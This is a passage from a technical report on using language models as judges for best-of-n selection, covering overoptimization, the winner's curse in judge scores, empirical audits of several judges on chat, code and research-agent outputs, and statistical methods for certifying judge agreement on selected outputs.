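Sampling more answers sometimes leads to overoptimization, according to *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025), a theoretical paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. In its model, each answer is a number, and the generator's answers to a question follow a normal distribution. The judge has its own estimate of the correct number, which may be wrong, and scores each answer by how close it is to that estimate. The loss is the squared distance between the chosen answer and the correct number.

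The system picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. A temperature T sets how much the scores affect the choice. At T = 0 the system always picks the top-scoring answer, which is best-of-n, and at very high T it nearly ignores the judge's scores.

If the judge's estimate is close enough to the truth, the loss falls with every extra sample. If it is far enough off, the loss can fall at first and then rise, in which case a finite n is best. The formula for that n assumes a temperature much larger than the variance of the generator's answers, so it describes a system that follows the judge only loosely.

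They also give a version for any generator, judge and loss, again at high temperature. To a good approximation,

change in loss = −a × (1 − 1/n) + b × (1 − 1/n) × (1 − 2/n).

The number a is positive when higher-scored answers tend to have lower loss, so the first term is the benefit of using the judge. The number b is positive when bad answers tend to get unusual scores, either very high or very low. Some of those bad answers get the top scores, and the second term is the resulting harm, which takes more samples to appear. The minimum is at n = 4/(3 − a/b) if b is positive and a is between b and 3b. If a is 2.5 times b, the best n is 8. Exceeding it does little harm in this case, since unlimited samples still give 98% of the improvement at n = 8.

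Best-of-n is the case T = 0. Halder and Pehlevan find that as n grows, its loss approaches the square of the judge's error, because with enough samples some answer will land almost exactly on the judge's number and the system will return it. Their formula shows that the loss can approach this limit from above or below. If it approaches from below, some smaller n gives a lower loss.

For example, suppose the generator's answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the truth is 1 and the judge's estimate is 2. The average loss is 2 for a random answer, 0.42 for best-of-6, 0.61 for best-of-16 and 0.92 for best-of-64, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The loss rises again because selection moves the average answer from 0 towards 2, past the truth at 1. If the truth is 2 and the judge's estimate is 1, the loss falls from 5 towards 1 and never rises, because moving towards the judge's estimate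 also moves the answer closer to the truth. The judge is wrong by the same amount in both cases, so the size of its error doesn't determine whether a finite best n exists.

The model shows how a best n can arise, but it can't predict that value for a real system. It assumes independent samples, and its main results also assume normally distributed numerical answers and a judge that scores them against the wrong number but makes no random errors. Halder and Pehlevan describe their experiments with language models as qualitative support, not as a test of the exact formulas.

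### From trained reward models to prompted judges

Halder and Pehlevan tested both kinds of judge on answers from several small language models to questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. One judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model prompted to score each answer from 0 to 10. The other was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model trained to check each step of a solution.

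With the prompted judge, accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples, and for answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct the gain was only about 1%. With the trained reward model, accuracy rose from 77% to 87%, and errors fell almost continuously, but slowly, as n grew. Halder and Pehlevan estimate that the error rate fell in proportion to n^−0.187 for the Llama model and n^−0.063 for a small DeepSeek model. At those rates, halving the errors takes about 40 times as many samples for the Llama model and about 60,000 times as many for the DeepSeek model. A more capable prompted judge than Mistral-7B might do much better, so the comparison is better evidence about these two judges than about prompted judges in general.

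Some of the results for reward models apply to any judge. The KL formula depends only on the order of the scores, so it also limits the pressure from a prompted judge. With any judge, true quality can also rise and then fall as n grows, for the reason given in the last section.

The numerical laws carry over less well to prompted judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's constants describe a family of proxies of different sizes trained on the same labels, and nobody can work out a prompted judge's β from its parameter count. Aouad and colleagues' law depends on M, the number of comparisons in the judge's training data. A developer who writes instructions for an existing chat model may have no such comparisons, and then can't use the law to choose n.

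The wording of the instructions is another source of error for prompted judges, and the reward-model experiments didn't vary it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had several judges score the same 1,920 programs under a strict instruction and a lenient one, with unit tests as the reference. After best-of-16 selection, the sign of the gap between judge scores and test results depended on the instruction. Training a generator against a judge had widened the same kind of gap, and best-of-16 selection widened it without any training.

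Some prompted judges keep improving results over the range of n that people use. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested judges on open-ended questions and found that the average gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points with 4 samples to 17.2 points with 40. But 40 samples are only 2.7 nats, and a curve like the one in the table above wouldn't peak until 4 nats. The gains were also measured by a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, and one of the two judges was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family. If both overrate the same kind of answer, part of the measured gain comes from their shared error.

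## LLM judges tested as selectors

Most of the selection experiments so far used trained reward models as judges. Three preprints from 2026 tested prompted LLM judges instead. In each one, a judge scored several outputs for the same task, and the researchers checked its choice against a reference. The outputs were chatbot answers, computer programs and the work of research agents.

### Four chatbot answers per prompt

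Landesberg ran the largest test, which is also the source of the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 in the section on judges that give scores. For each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, GPT-5 read four answers separately and scored each from 0 to 100. The system kept the answer with the highest score and broke ties at random.

Landesberg measured the recovery rate, which is the judge's gain over a random pick divided by a perfect selector's gain over a random pick. Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74 and a perfect selector gets 0.90, so a judge whose picks average 0.78 recovers about a quarter of the possible gain.

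As reported earlier, GPT-5 recovered 21% of the gain a perfect selector would have achieved. It picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick. Other figures in the audit imply that a perfect selector would have raised the average reference score by roughly 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that GPT-5 raised it by about 0.02.

The judge's overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores came mostly from differences between prompts. As an extreme example, suppose two answers to an easy prompt have reference scores of 90 and 88, and two answers to a hard prompt have 42 and 40. If a judge gives the easy pair 91 and 93 and the hard pair 44 and 46, its correlation with the reference over all four answers is above 0.99, but it picks the worse answer both times. Subtracting each prompt's average from the scores leaves only the differences between answers to the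 same prompt, and the correlation between those is −1.

The choice of test answers can also inflate a judge's overall scores. In Landesberg's data, adding a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovery rate from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the four serious answers apart. A developer who tests a judge on a mix of good and terrible answers will therefore learn little about how it chooses among decent ones.

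Rescaling the scores to match the reference didn't help either. Across several judges, it raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but left the recovery rate almost unchanged, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the winner.

Landesberg also compared five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery rate |
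|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

In the normal model, the recovery rate equals the within-prompt correlation. For all five judges, the actual recovery rate was within about six percentage points of that correlation, while the overall correlation overestimated it by 11 to 23 points. A developer can therefore forecast best-of-4 results fairly well from a modest set of labelled answers, as long as the set has several answers per prompt. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The forecast may fail at larger n, where the winner depends on the extreme top of the judge's ranking.

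### Where the reference scores came from

These recovery rates depend on reference scores whose origin is unclear. Landesberg used the scores supplied with the data and didn't recompute them from human votes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), an earlier paper with a nearly identical design, used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, five sources of answers (one deliberately unhelpful), and reference scores from GPT-5. If the later data came from the same source, the audit measured how well one AI judge predicts another's scores, and GPT-5.2's lead in the table might partly reflect a preference it shares with GPT-5. This is only a suspicion, because one remark in the later paper implies that the labels were human.

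The pool of answers also differs from ordinary best-of-n, where every answer comes from one generator. Two of the four answers came from the same Llama 3.3 70B setup, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. A judge could therefore pick better answers by recognizing which model tends to be better.

Landesberg ran a small pilot of the ordinary case, in which a judge chooses among samples from one model. Llama 3.3 70B produced four samples for each prompt, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but the recovery rate was only 2.2%. The pilot's 24 prompts are too few to establish that selection does so badly in general, though this is the part of the audit that most resembles what developers do. The overall correlation again did not reveal how poor the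 selection was.

### Tied scores and side-by-side comparisons

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. Landesberg reports that at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. A random tie-break then picks the best answer at most about half the time, even if the best answer is always among those tied for the top score.

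A simulation in the same paper suggests that rounding does little damage by itself. With the judge's noise held fixed, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered the recovery rate from 57.6% to 54.9%, though rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. GPT-5's ties probably come more from how it assigns scores than from the coarse scale, since a judge that gives most decent answers the same score will tie often on any scale.

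Another way to break ties is pairwise judging, in which the judge reads two answers side by side and picks the better one, rather than scoring each separately (pointwise judging). Landesberg tried both on the same 7,000 pairs with GPT-5. Pointwise scores tied on 60% of the pairs and recovered 21% of the possible gain, while pairwise verdicts tied on 4% and recovered 61%. On 3,662 pairs where the pointwise scores had tied but the reference preferred one answer, pairwise judging almost always produced a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often detect differences that its separate scores didn't record. Both recovery rates are somewhat too high, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

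Pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring when the system had to choose among four answers. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons per prompt. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12% of the gain with comparisons and 26% with pointwise scores, and the comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 69% with comparisons and 80% with pointwise scores. In an earlier analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparisons recovered 51% and pointwise scores 21%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

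GPT-5's pointwise scores recovered 80% of the gain on those 40 prompts but 21% on the full 5,000, and Landesberg doesn't explain the difference. The recovery rate must depend heavily on the sample of prompts, the candidates or the reference, so a team would need to run a comparison on its own task. Landesberg concludes that comparisons help only when the individual verdicts are accurate enough.

Scoring each answer several times also breaks ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But GPT-5's accuracy at picking the best answer rose by only three percentage points, so most of the broken ties didn't lead to a better choice.

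### Weak ranking and the winner's curse

A judge that can't rank answers to the same prompt has a different problem from the winner's curse. If it gives all four answers an 85, the system picks one at random, and the user gets an ordinary answer that is no more overrated than the others. Selection does no harm, but it wastes three extra samples and four judge calls.

The winner's curse occurs only when a judge rates some answers above others at least partly by mistake. GPT-5 also made some of these mistakes, as its shrinkage factor of about 0.4 implies, but its ties kept most of the answers' apparent advantages small. The audit measured how good the winners were but didn't compare the judge's scores for them with their reference scores, so it doesn't directly show the size of the curse.

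Both problems make agreement on random outputs misleading. A developer who relies on a good overall agreement figure will expect too much improvement from selection if the judge ranks weakly, and will trust the judge's verdict on the winner too much if there is a winner's curse. Both problems appeared in one system in the next test.

### Sixteen programs and hidden unit tests

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by Chenyu Zhou of the Institute of Science Tokyo, is mostly about training a model against its own judgments, but it also includes a best-of-n experiment with no training. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The same model then read each program alongside its problem and accepted or rejected it without running it. The system picked at random among the accepted programs, and unit tests that the judge never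 saw provided the reference label.

Zhou measured the gap between the share of winners the judge accepted and the share that passed the tests, varying the number of programs per problem (n) from 1 to 16 on one pool of programs. At n = 1, the gap was 0.20 and 27% of the programs passed. At n = 16, the gap was 0.588 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.67) and 29% of the winners passed. These figures imply that the judge's acceptance rate rose from about 47% to about 88%. Across three sets of samples, the gap at n = 16 averaged 0.55.

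This is a large winner's curse. If the judge accepts 59 percentage points more winners than are correct, its verdict is wrong on at least 59% of winners, so its agreement rate on them is at most 41%. In a separate audit of single programs, the same model accepted 88% of correct ones and 44.5% of wrong ones, which gives an agreement rate of about 65%. The audit left out invalid programs and may have used different instructions, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

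The acceptance rate went up mainly because the judge had more chances to accept something. It accepted nearly half of all programs, so it usually accepted at least one out of 16. The judge's acceptance of the winner is therefore weak evidence that the winner works.

The programs' pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%, probably because the problems varied widely in difficulty, as they did in the earlier experiments with resampling. By the formula for accept/reject judges, a judge with the error rates from the audit would have raised the rate to about 42% if every problem had been equally hard.

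The gap can't exceed the fraction of winners that are wrong. Here 71% of the winners were wrong, so the gap of 0.588 was most of the possible 0.71. The same judge would produce a much smaller gap with a generator that solved 95% of the problems, although the judge might be no better at spotting mistakes.

### Larger judges and different instructions

Zhou also had other judges score these programs, most of them under both the strict and the lenient instruction from the last section. The wording differed only slightly (one caption calls it a one-word change). The table gives the gap at n = 16, which is negative when the judge accepted fewer winners than passed the tests.

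| Judge | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (the generator) | 0.59 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.11 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Qwen3-8B, a larger judge from the same family, had a smaller gap, but the gap remained. In the audit of single programs, it accepted about 95% of the correct programs and 26% of the wrong ones, for an agreement rate of roughly 80%. On best-of-16 winners, its agreement rate was at most 62%. A developer relying on the audit would overestimate the judge's reliability on winners by at least 18 points, though the same caution about the comparison applies.

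Judges from other companies weren't reliably better. Gemma-3-12B accepted 60% of the wrong programs in the audit, more than the small Qwen model. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B also shared errors. All three accepted the same wrong program 16% of the time, 2.4 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Llama-3.1-8B's result depended almost entirely on the instruction. Under a strict instruction, it accepted 10% of correct single programs and no wrong ones. Under a more lenient one, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. It could barely tell correct programs from wrong ones in either case. A small negative gap like Llama's therefore doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that rejects nearly everything can have one too. A judge can even have a gap of zero if its false accepts and false rejects cancel out.

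Zhou repeated the experiment on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition for secondary-school students. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each problem and judged its own answers. Under the strict instruction, the gap at n = 16 was 0.35. The same model had a slightly negative gap on the code problems under that instruction, so a test on one task may not predict even the direction of a judge's error on another.

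The maths result is less secure than the one for code. The maths test used few problems, 21% of the answers were cut off, and 32% had no readable final answer. Zhou checked whether these faulty answers had created the gap. Among the 300 complete and readable answers, the gap for a single answer was 0.14 under the strict instruction and 0.29 under the lenient one. When Zhou counted every faulty answer as a rejection by the judge, the gaps were 0.09 and 0.18. These checks make it unlikely that faulty answers alone produced the overacceptance of single answers, but they don't cover the larger gap at n = 16.

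The code result would be more informative with a stronger generator. A 1.7-billion-parameter model judging its own programs is close to a worst case, since it often can't solve the problem itself. Zhou found that having a judge write its own solution first narrowed the gap for the larger judges and widened it for the smallest.

### Finding the research run without a planted flaw

The third test used long outputs. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. For each test case, a language model inserted one specific flaw into an agent's run or its final report. Two annotators checked that the flaw was there, that the original didn't have it, and that the edit had introduced no other major problem. Some flaws were small, such as two swapped citation numbers or "selenate"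 changed to "selenite", a different chemical compound.

The judge scored the original and the flawed copy separately, and succeeded if it scored the original higher. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate on flaws in the agent's reasoning (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest on flaws in tool use (54.5%) and in the final report (47.5%). Newer or more expensive models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, caught 53% of the tool-use flaws but only 19% of the reasoning flaws. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 50% expected from guessing, because Wang and colleagues counted a tie as a failure, and a judge that misses a small flaw will often give both versions the same score.

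The researchers then grouped each original with four to seven flawed copies, to imitate best-of-n selection. The judge succeeded only if the original scored higher than every copy. Accuracy was lower than with single pairs. It fell most when the judge read the agents' full runs and less when it read only the final reports, probably because several reports are easier to compare than several long runs.

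Some of this fall is arithmetic. If a judge had an independent 50% chance of ranking the original above each of five copies, it would rank it above all five only 3% of the time. The chances aren't independent, though, because every comparison uses the same score for the original. The strict treatment of ties also makes the test harsher than real selection. If the original and four copies tie for the top score of 8, the test counts this as a failure, but a system that breaks ties at random would pick the original one time in five.

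The judges did better when Wang and colleagues had them score a single step, with the earlier steps as context, instead of the whole run. For reasoning flaws, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. Judges that give one overall score apparently miss local errors in long outputs. But the researchers knew which step they had altered. A developer would have to score every step to find an error, which costs more and creates more chances for false alarms.

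A set of flawed copies also differs from a set of ordinary samples, which vary in many ways at once and may all have flaws. The originals here weren't free of errors either, since the annotators checked only for the flaw in question. The test measures whether a judge notices a known flaw, not how often the flaws in naturally sampled outputs mislead it.

### Comparing the three tests

The tests differ in what they call the truth and in what they measure, so their numbers can't be averaged or ranked.

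| Test | Judge | Generator | n | Reference | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg, main audit | GPT-5 | Several Llama setups | 4 | Stored scores of unclear origin | Recovered 21% of the possible gain |
| Landesberg, pilot | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | GPT-5.2's scores | Recovered 2% of the possible gain |
| *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, code | Qwen3-1.7B | The same model | 1 to 16 | Hidden unit tests | Gap rose from 0.20 to 0.59 |
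| *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, maths | Ministral-3-8B | The same model | 16 | Known answers | Gap of 0.35 |
| *Time to REFLECT* | Various LLM judges | Agent runs plus flawed copies | 5 to 8 | Planted flaws | Lower accuracy than on single pairs |

All three studies support the claim that a judge's performance on single outputs or pairs can overstate how well it selects. Only the code experiment reported how a judge's verdicts on winners change as n grows, which is the central question about the winner's curse, and it used small models. Landesberg's audit used much stronger judges but kept n at 4 and didn't measure how much they overrated the winners.

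How well LLM judges select depends on the judge and the task, so the tests don't support a general claim that they are poor selectors. In the same set-up, GPT-5.2 recovered 69% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered 19%. Results for the same method also vary by task. For instance, the combined score beat LLM judges' accept/reject verdicts on MATH-500 but did worse than a single judge call on GPQA.

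The reference labels limit all of this evidence. Unit tests and known answers are independent of the judge, but they exist only for tasks such as code and maths. For open-ended answers, Landesberg's pilot used another AI model as the reference, and the main audit may have done so too, so errors shared by the judge and the reference model could inflate the results. None of the three tests had people rate the winning outputs after selection, so the tests don't measure how often human raters would agree with a judge about the answers users receive.

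## Agreement guarantees for selected outputs

The tests in the last section estimated how well particular judges select. Some developers want a guarantee instead, such as 95% confidence that a judge agrees with people on at least 90% of the outputs it accepts. Statisticians can use a few hundred human labels to produce such a guarantee for ordinary outputs. That guarantee doesn't carry over to best-of-n winners in general, but developers can certify winners in other ways, some inexpensive.

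### Certifying a judge on ordinary outputs

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed Cascaded Selective Evaluation, in which a pairwise judge attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each verdict and abstains if the confidence is below a threshold. The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable chance that the procedure fails. The procedure looks for a threshold such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the judge disagrees with people on at most a share α of the pairs it gives a verdict on.

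The developer needs a calibration set of pairs with human preferences. Most of Jung and colleagues' experiments used 500 pairs. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each pair. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, the developer counts the pairs above it and how often the judge disagrees with the human preference on those pairs, then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. This limit is the highest true rate at which seeing so few disagreements would still have probability δ. The developer lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds α.

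For example, let α and δ both be 10%. Suppose 100 calibration pairs have a confidence above 0.95, and the judge disagrees with people on 4 of them. The upper limit is 7.8%, so this threshold passes. A threshold of 0.9 also passes, with 14 disagreements in 200 pairs and a limit of 9.9%. At 0.85 there are 20 disagreements in 240 pairs. The observed rate is 8.3%, but the limit is about 11%, so this threshold fails and the developer uses 0.9. The judge will then abstain on about 60% of new pairs.

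Keeping a margin between the observed rate and the limit makes the target much more likely to be met on new data. Jung and colleagues split data from Chatbot Arena into calibration and test pairs 1,000 times, with a target of 85% agreement. When they set GPT-4's threshold by the observed rate alone, the test pairs met the target in 54% of the splits. The full procedure, which includes the margin, met it in 91%, about what a δ of 10% should give, and returned a verdict on 63% of the pairs. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people on about 78% of them.

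"Cascaded" means that a cheap model judges each pair first, and the system saves money by passing the pair to a more expensive model only if the cheap one isn't confident enough. The guarantee covers the whole chain. To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues show the judge a few past choices by each of several human annotators and check how much the resulting predictions agree.

The procedure works well only if agreement rises with confidence, and Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found cases where it doesn't. They train a small neural network to turn the judge's predictions into a confidence score whose ordering better matches agreement, and report that more runs then meet their target.

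Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that a judge's confidence tracks agreement less closely when the judge has to choose among more than two answers, because the confidence is spread over all the candidates. They measured how often a higher confidence threshold went with lower agreement, where 0 means never and 0.5 is what a random order would give. For Qwen2.5-72B on a summarization dataset, the figure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with twenty.

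Li and colleagues' solution has two stages. The first produces a shortlist that contains the answer people prefer with probability at least 1 − α. The second picks one answer from the shortlist if its lead over the others is large enough, and otherwise abstains. If each stage has an error limit of 10%, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred answer less often when the winner's lead is larger, which Li and colleagues tested but didn't prove.

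### Where best-of-n breaks the guarantee

The upper limit on the disagreement rate assumes that verdicts are independent and that each has the same probability of being a disagreement. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use a limit of this kind in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* to certify judges of factual answers. They explain that the assumption holds because the calibration items are independent draws from one distribution, and whether the judge gives a verdict on an item depends only on that item.

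Best-of-n violates the second condition if the items are single outputs. During calibration, the developer draws one output per prompt and measures the error rate among those above the threshold. In use, whether the system returns a given output depends on the scores of the other n − 1. Among outputs above the threshold, high-scoring ones therefore make up a larger share of what the system returns than of the calibration set. The error rate among winners averages over this different mix of scores, and the calibration data doesn't bound it without a further assumption.

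The size of the change depends on the judge. For the ten-point judge from an earlier section, a precision guarantee of, say, 70% would hold for best-of-8 winners but fail for best-of-256 winners, only 40% of which were correct.

The guarantee still holds if the system returns the first output that passes the threshold and all prompts are equally hard, because extra tries then don't change the precision. If prompts differ in difficulty, the precision can fall, as it did in the mixed-prompt example.

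Jung and colleagues calibrated on pairs of answers from some chatbots and tested on pairs from others, and the procedure still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging for a developer who changes generators, but it doesn't cover selection, because a new chatbot's answers may differ in quality but haven't been picked for their high scores from this judge.

A pairwise judge has the same problem in a knockout tournament. With sixteen answers, the first round resembles a calibration set of random pairs. But the two finalists have each won three comparisons under the same judge, so both are more likely than a random answer to have features the judge overrates.

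*Certified by Abstention* (2026) describes a direct test in which a verifier accepts or rejects a language model's step-by-step solutions. The experiment set the verifier's threshold on unselected solutions to half of the problems, then applied it to best-of-n solutions to the other half. Among the runs on Qwen3-4B in which the verifier accepted anything, the error rate rose with selection from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target for a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal state) and from 0.78 to 1.12 times for a confidence score.

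The overall failure rate did not show this. The error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all runs, within the permitted δ, but only because the verifier accepted nothing in most runs. In the runs where it accepted some winners, the average error was too high, and those are the runs that apply to a developer whose threshold accepts some winners.

### The worst case

A simple argument limits how bad winners can be. Let e be the share of all random outputs that are false accepts. The winner can only be a false accept if at least one of the n outputs is. The chance that none of them is equals (1 − e)^n, so the share of false accepts among winners is at most

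1 − (1 − e)^n.

If e is 1%, the limit is about 15% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100. The argument depends on the draws being independent, but not on how the judge scores them. It also holds when some prompts have more false accepts than others, because concentrating the false accepts on fewer prompts lowers the average chance of drawing at least one.

The share of false accepts among winners reaches the limit if every prompt has the same share of false accepts and the judge always scores them above everything else. The wrong but fluent answer in this report's opening example was such a false accept. If the judge always scores false accepts below the correct outputs it accepts, their share among winners falls towards zero.

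The table shows both extremes and a middle case, in which the system picks at random among the accepted outputs. In all three, 50% of the outputs are correct and accepted, 1% are false accepts, and 49% are wrong and rejected, so the judge's agreement rate on random outputs is 99%.

| n | False accepts score highest | Random pick among accepted outputs | False accepts score below all correct outputs |
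|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 15% | 2.0% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.0% | practically 0% |

A guarantee on random outputs limits only e, so it can't distinguish between these columns. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of random outputs and the developer has certified that at most 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. Then e is at most 1%, and in the worst case 15% of best-of-16 winners are false accepts. The actual figure could be anywhere from nearly zero to 15%.

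### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Another approach accepts that the judge makes errors and corrects for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. If the judge accepts a share A of the outputs, its true-accept rate is t and its false-accept rate is f, then

share of correct outputs = (A − f) / (t − f).

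Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct outputs (t = 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (f = 0.3). If half of the outputs are correct, the judge accepts 60% of them, and the formula gives (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), which is 50%. The developer estimates t and f from a human-labeled calibration set. In one test, the correction removed most of the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of how often people preferred each of six chatbots.

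The formula stays accurate when the new outputs are better or worse on average than the calibration outputs. Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections become inaccurate in this case. The formula assumes that t and f stay the same, which is reasonable when the same judge scores ordinary outputs from two sources, since the judge should be about equally likely to accept a wrong output from either source.

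Best-of-n changes both rates, because it picks the outputs that the judge scored highest. In the normal example with a bar of 2 from the section on judges that give scores, the judge accepts about 7% of random wrong outputs but about 69% of wrong best-of-16 winners. Its true-accept rate rises from 64% to 93%.

The judge accepts 73% of best-of-16 winners, but only 17% of the winners are acceptable. With the error rates from random outputs, the correction formula estimates that 117% are acceptable. A developer would at least notice that this number is impossible. At n = 4 the estimate is 37%, which looks plausible, but only 7% of the winners are acceptable. In both cases the corrected estimate is further from the true rate than the judge's raw acceptance rate is, because the formula uses the false-accept rate from random outputs, which is too low for winners.

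Lee and colleagues compare their formula with other corrections, each of which assumes that something else stays the same. The table applies three of them to the best-of-16 winners and also gives the uncorrected rate.

| Method | What selection must leave unchanged | Estimated share acceptable (true share 17%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate, uncorrected | Not applicable | 73% |
| Error-rate formula | How often the judge accepts correct and wrong outputs | 117% |
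| Acceptance rate plus the average gap between label and verdict | That average gap | 67% |
| Accepted and rejected shares weighted by how often each verdict hides a correct output | How often an accepted or a rejected output is correct | 14% |

The last method comes closest because its assumption is nearly true in this example, where 18% of accepted random outputs and 22% of accepted winners are acceptable. It would fail in the mixed-prompt example, where precision fell by about a third. A developer can't know which quantity selection leaves unchanged without labelling some winners, and those labels would give the answer directly.

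### Labelling winners

The simplest valid method is to run the whole system on new prompts, with the same generator, judge and n, and get a human label for each winner. Each calibration item is then a prompt together with its n outputs. Because each winner depends only on its own item, the condition that Badshah and colleagues described holds again, and so does the upper limit on the error rate.

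If the judge's verdicts on 29 winners all match the human labels, the developer can be 95% confident that the agreement rate on winners is at least 90%. If the true rate were below 90%, the probability of 29 straight matches would be less than 0.9^29, or 4.7%. The same confidence in an agreement rate of at least 95% requires 59 winners, all matching, and a rate of at least 99% requires 299.

Getting the same certificate from random outputs with the worst-case limit would take many more labels. To be sure that at most 10% of best-of-16 winners are false accepts, the developer has to show that e is below 0.66%, which takes 455 random outputs with no false accepts. Best-of-100 takes 2,844. The worst-case method always needs about n times as many labels, but it covers any scoring behavior the judge might have.

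With n = 16, the system has to generate and score 464 outputs to produce the 29 winners. A good system can also fail the test by chance. If its true agreement rate on winners is 95%, all 29 verdicts will match only 23% of the time. A developer who expects a few errors should plan for a larger sample, since the same certificate allows one error among 46 winners, two among 61 or five among 103. With 103 winners, the 95% system would pass about 59% of the time.

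The developer has to fix the number of labeled winners in advance, because adding winners until the agreement rate looks good gives a bad system several chances to pass. A similar problem arises if a team labels 29 winners at each of six values of n and reports the best agreement rate, since that rate is also subject to the winner's curse. The team should choose n first and then certify it with new labels.

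The certificate covers only the system that produced the winners. The error rate could change with a different generator, new wording in the judge's instructions, a larger n or a different mix of prompts. The certificate also holds only on average over prompts, so the judge may be nearly always wrong on one topic despite 90% agreement overall.

Li and colleagues' two-stage procedure also treats the whole set of candidates as one item. It could therefore cover best-of-n selection if the calibration sets contain as many candidates as the system will use and come from the same source. They built their own candidate sets from four existing preference datasets, with about 3,000 sets for each combination of dataset and set size, and used half of them for calibration. The human label has to identify the best of all the candidates, which takes more work with twenty answers than labelling only the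 winner. The guarantee also differs because it concerns which answer is best, and the best of twenty answers can still be wrong.

Calibrating on winners can make the guarantee valid without improving the judge. *Certified by Abstention* also tested a threshold calibrated on solutions selected by the same best-of-n rule, which restored the guarantee at every n. At n = 32, though, the verifier accepted an average of 0.5% of winners or fewer in three of the four main settings. Based on the labels, almost no threshold could separate reliable winners from unreliable ones.

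### Guarantees for a chosen few winners

Many systems select twice. A team might use best-of-16 to answer 1,000 prompts, send the 50 winners with the highest scores directly to customers and have people check the rest. A certificate for all the winners doesn't cover those 50, because the team has again selected on the judge's score.

Conformal prediction handles this case by reporting a range around each score. In the basic version, the developer measures how far the judge's scores are from the human ratings on labelled items. If the difference is at most 1.5 points on 90% of those items, the developer reports each new score plus or minus about 1.5. The range contains the human rating with at least 90% probability, however the errors are distributed, as long as the labelled items and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference.

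Selection breaks exchangeability, which can push coverage well below its target. In *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024) predicted house prices with ranges meant to contain the true price 90% of the time, but the ranges contained it for only 61.5% of the houses that a selection rule picked. When they applied the same rule to the labelled houses and used only those that passed to set the width of the ranges, coverage among the selected houses rose to 91.4%.

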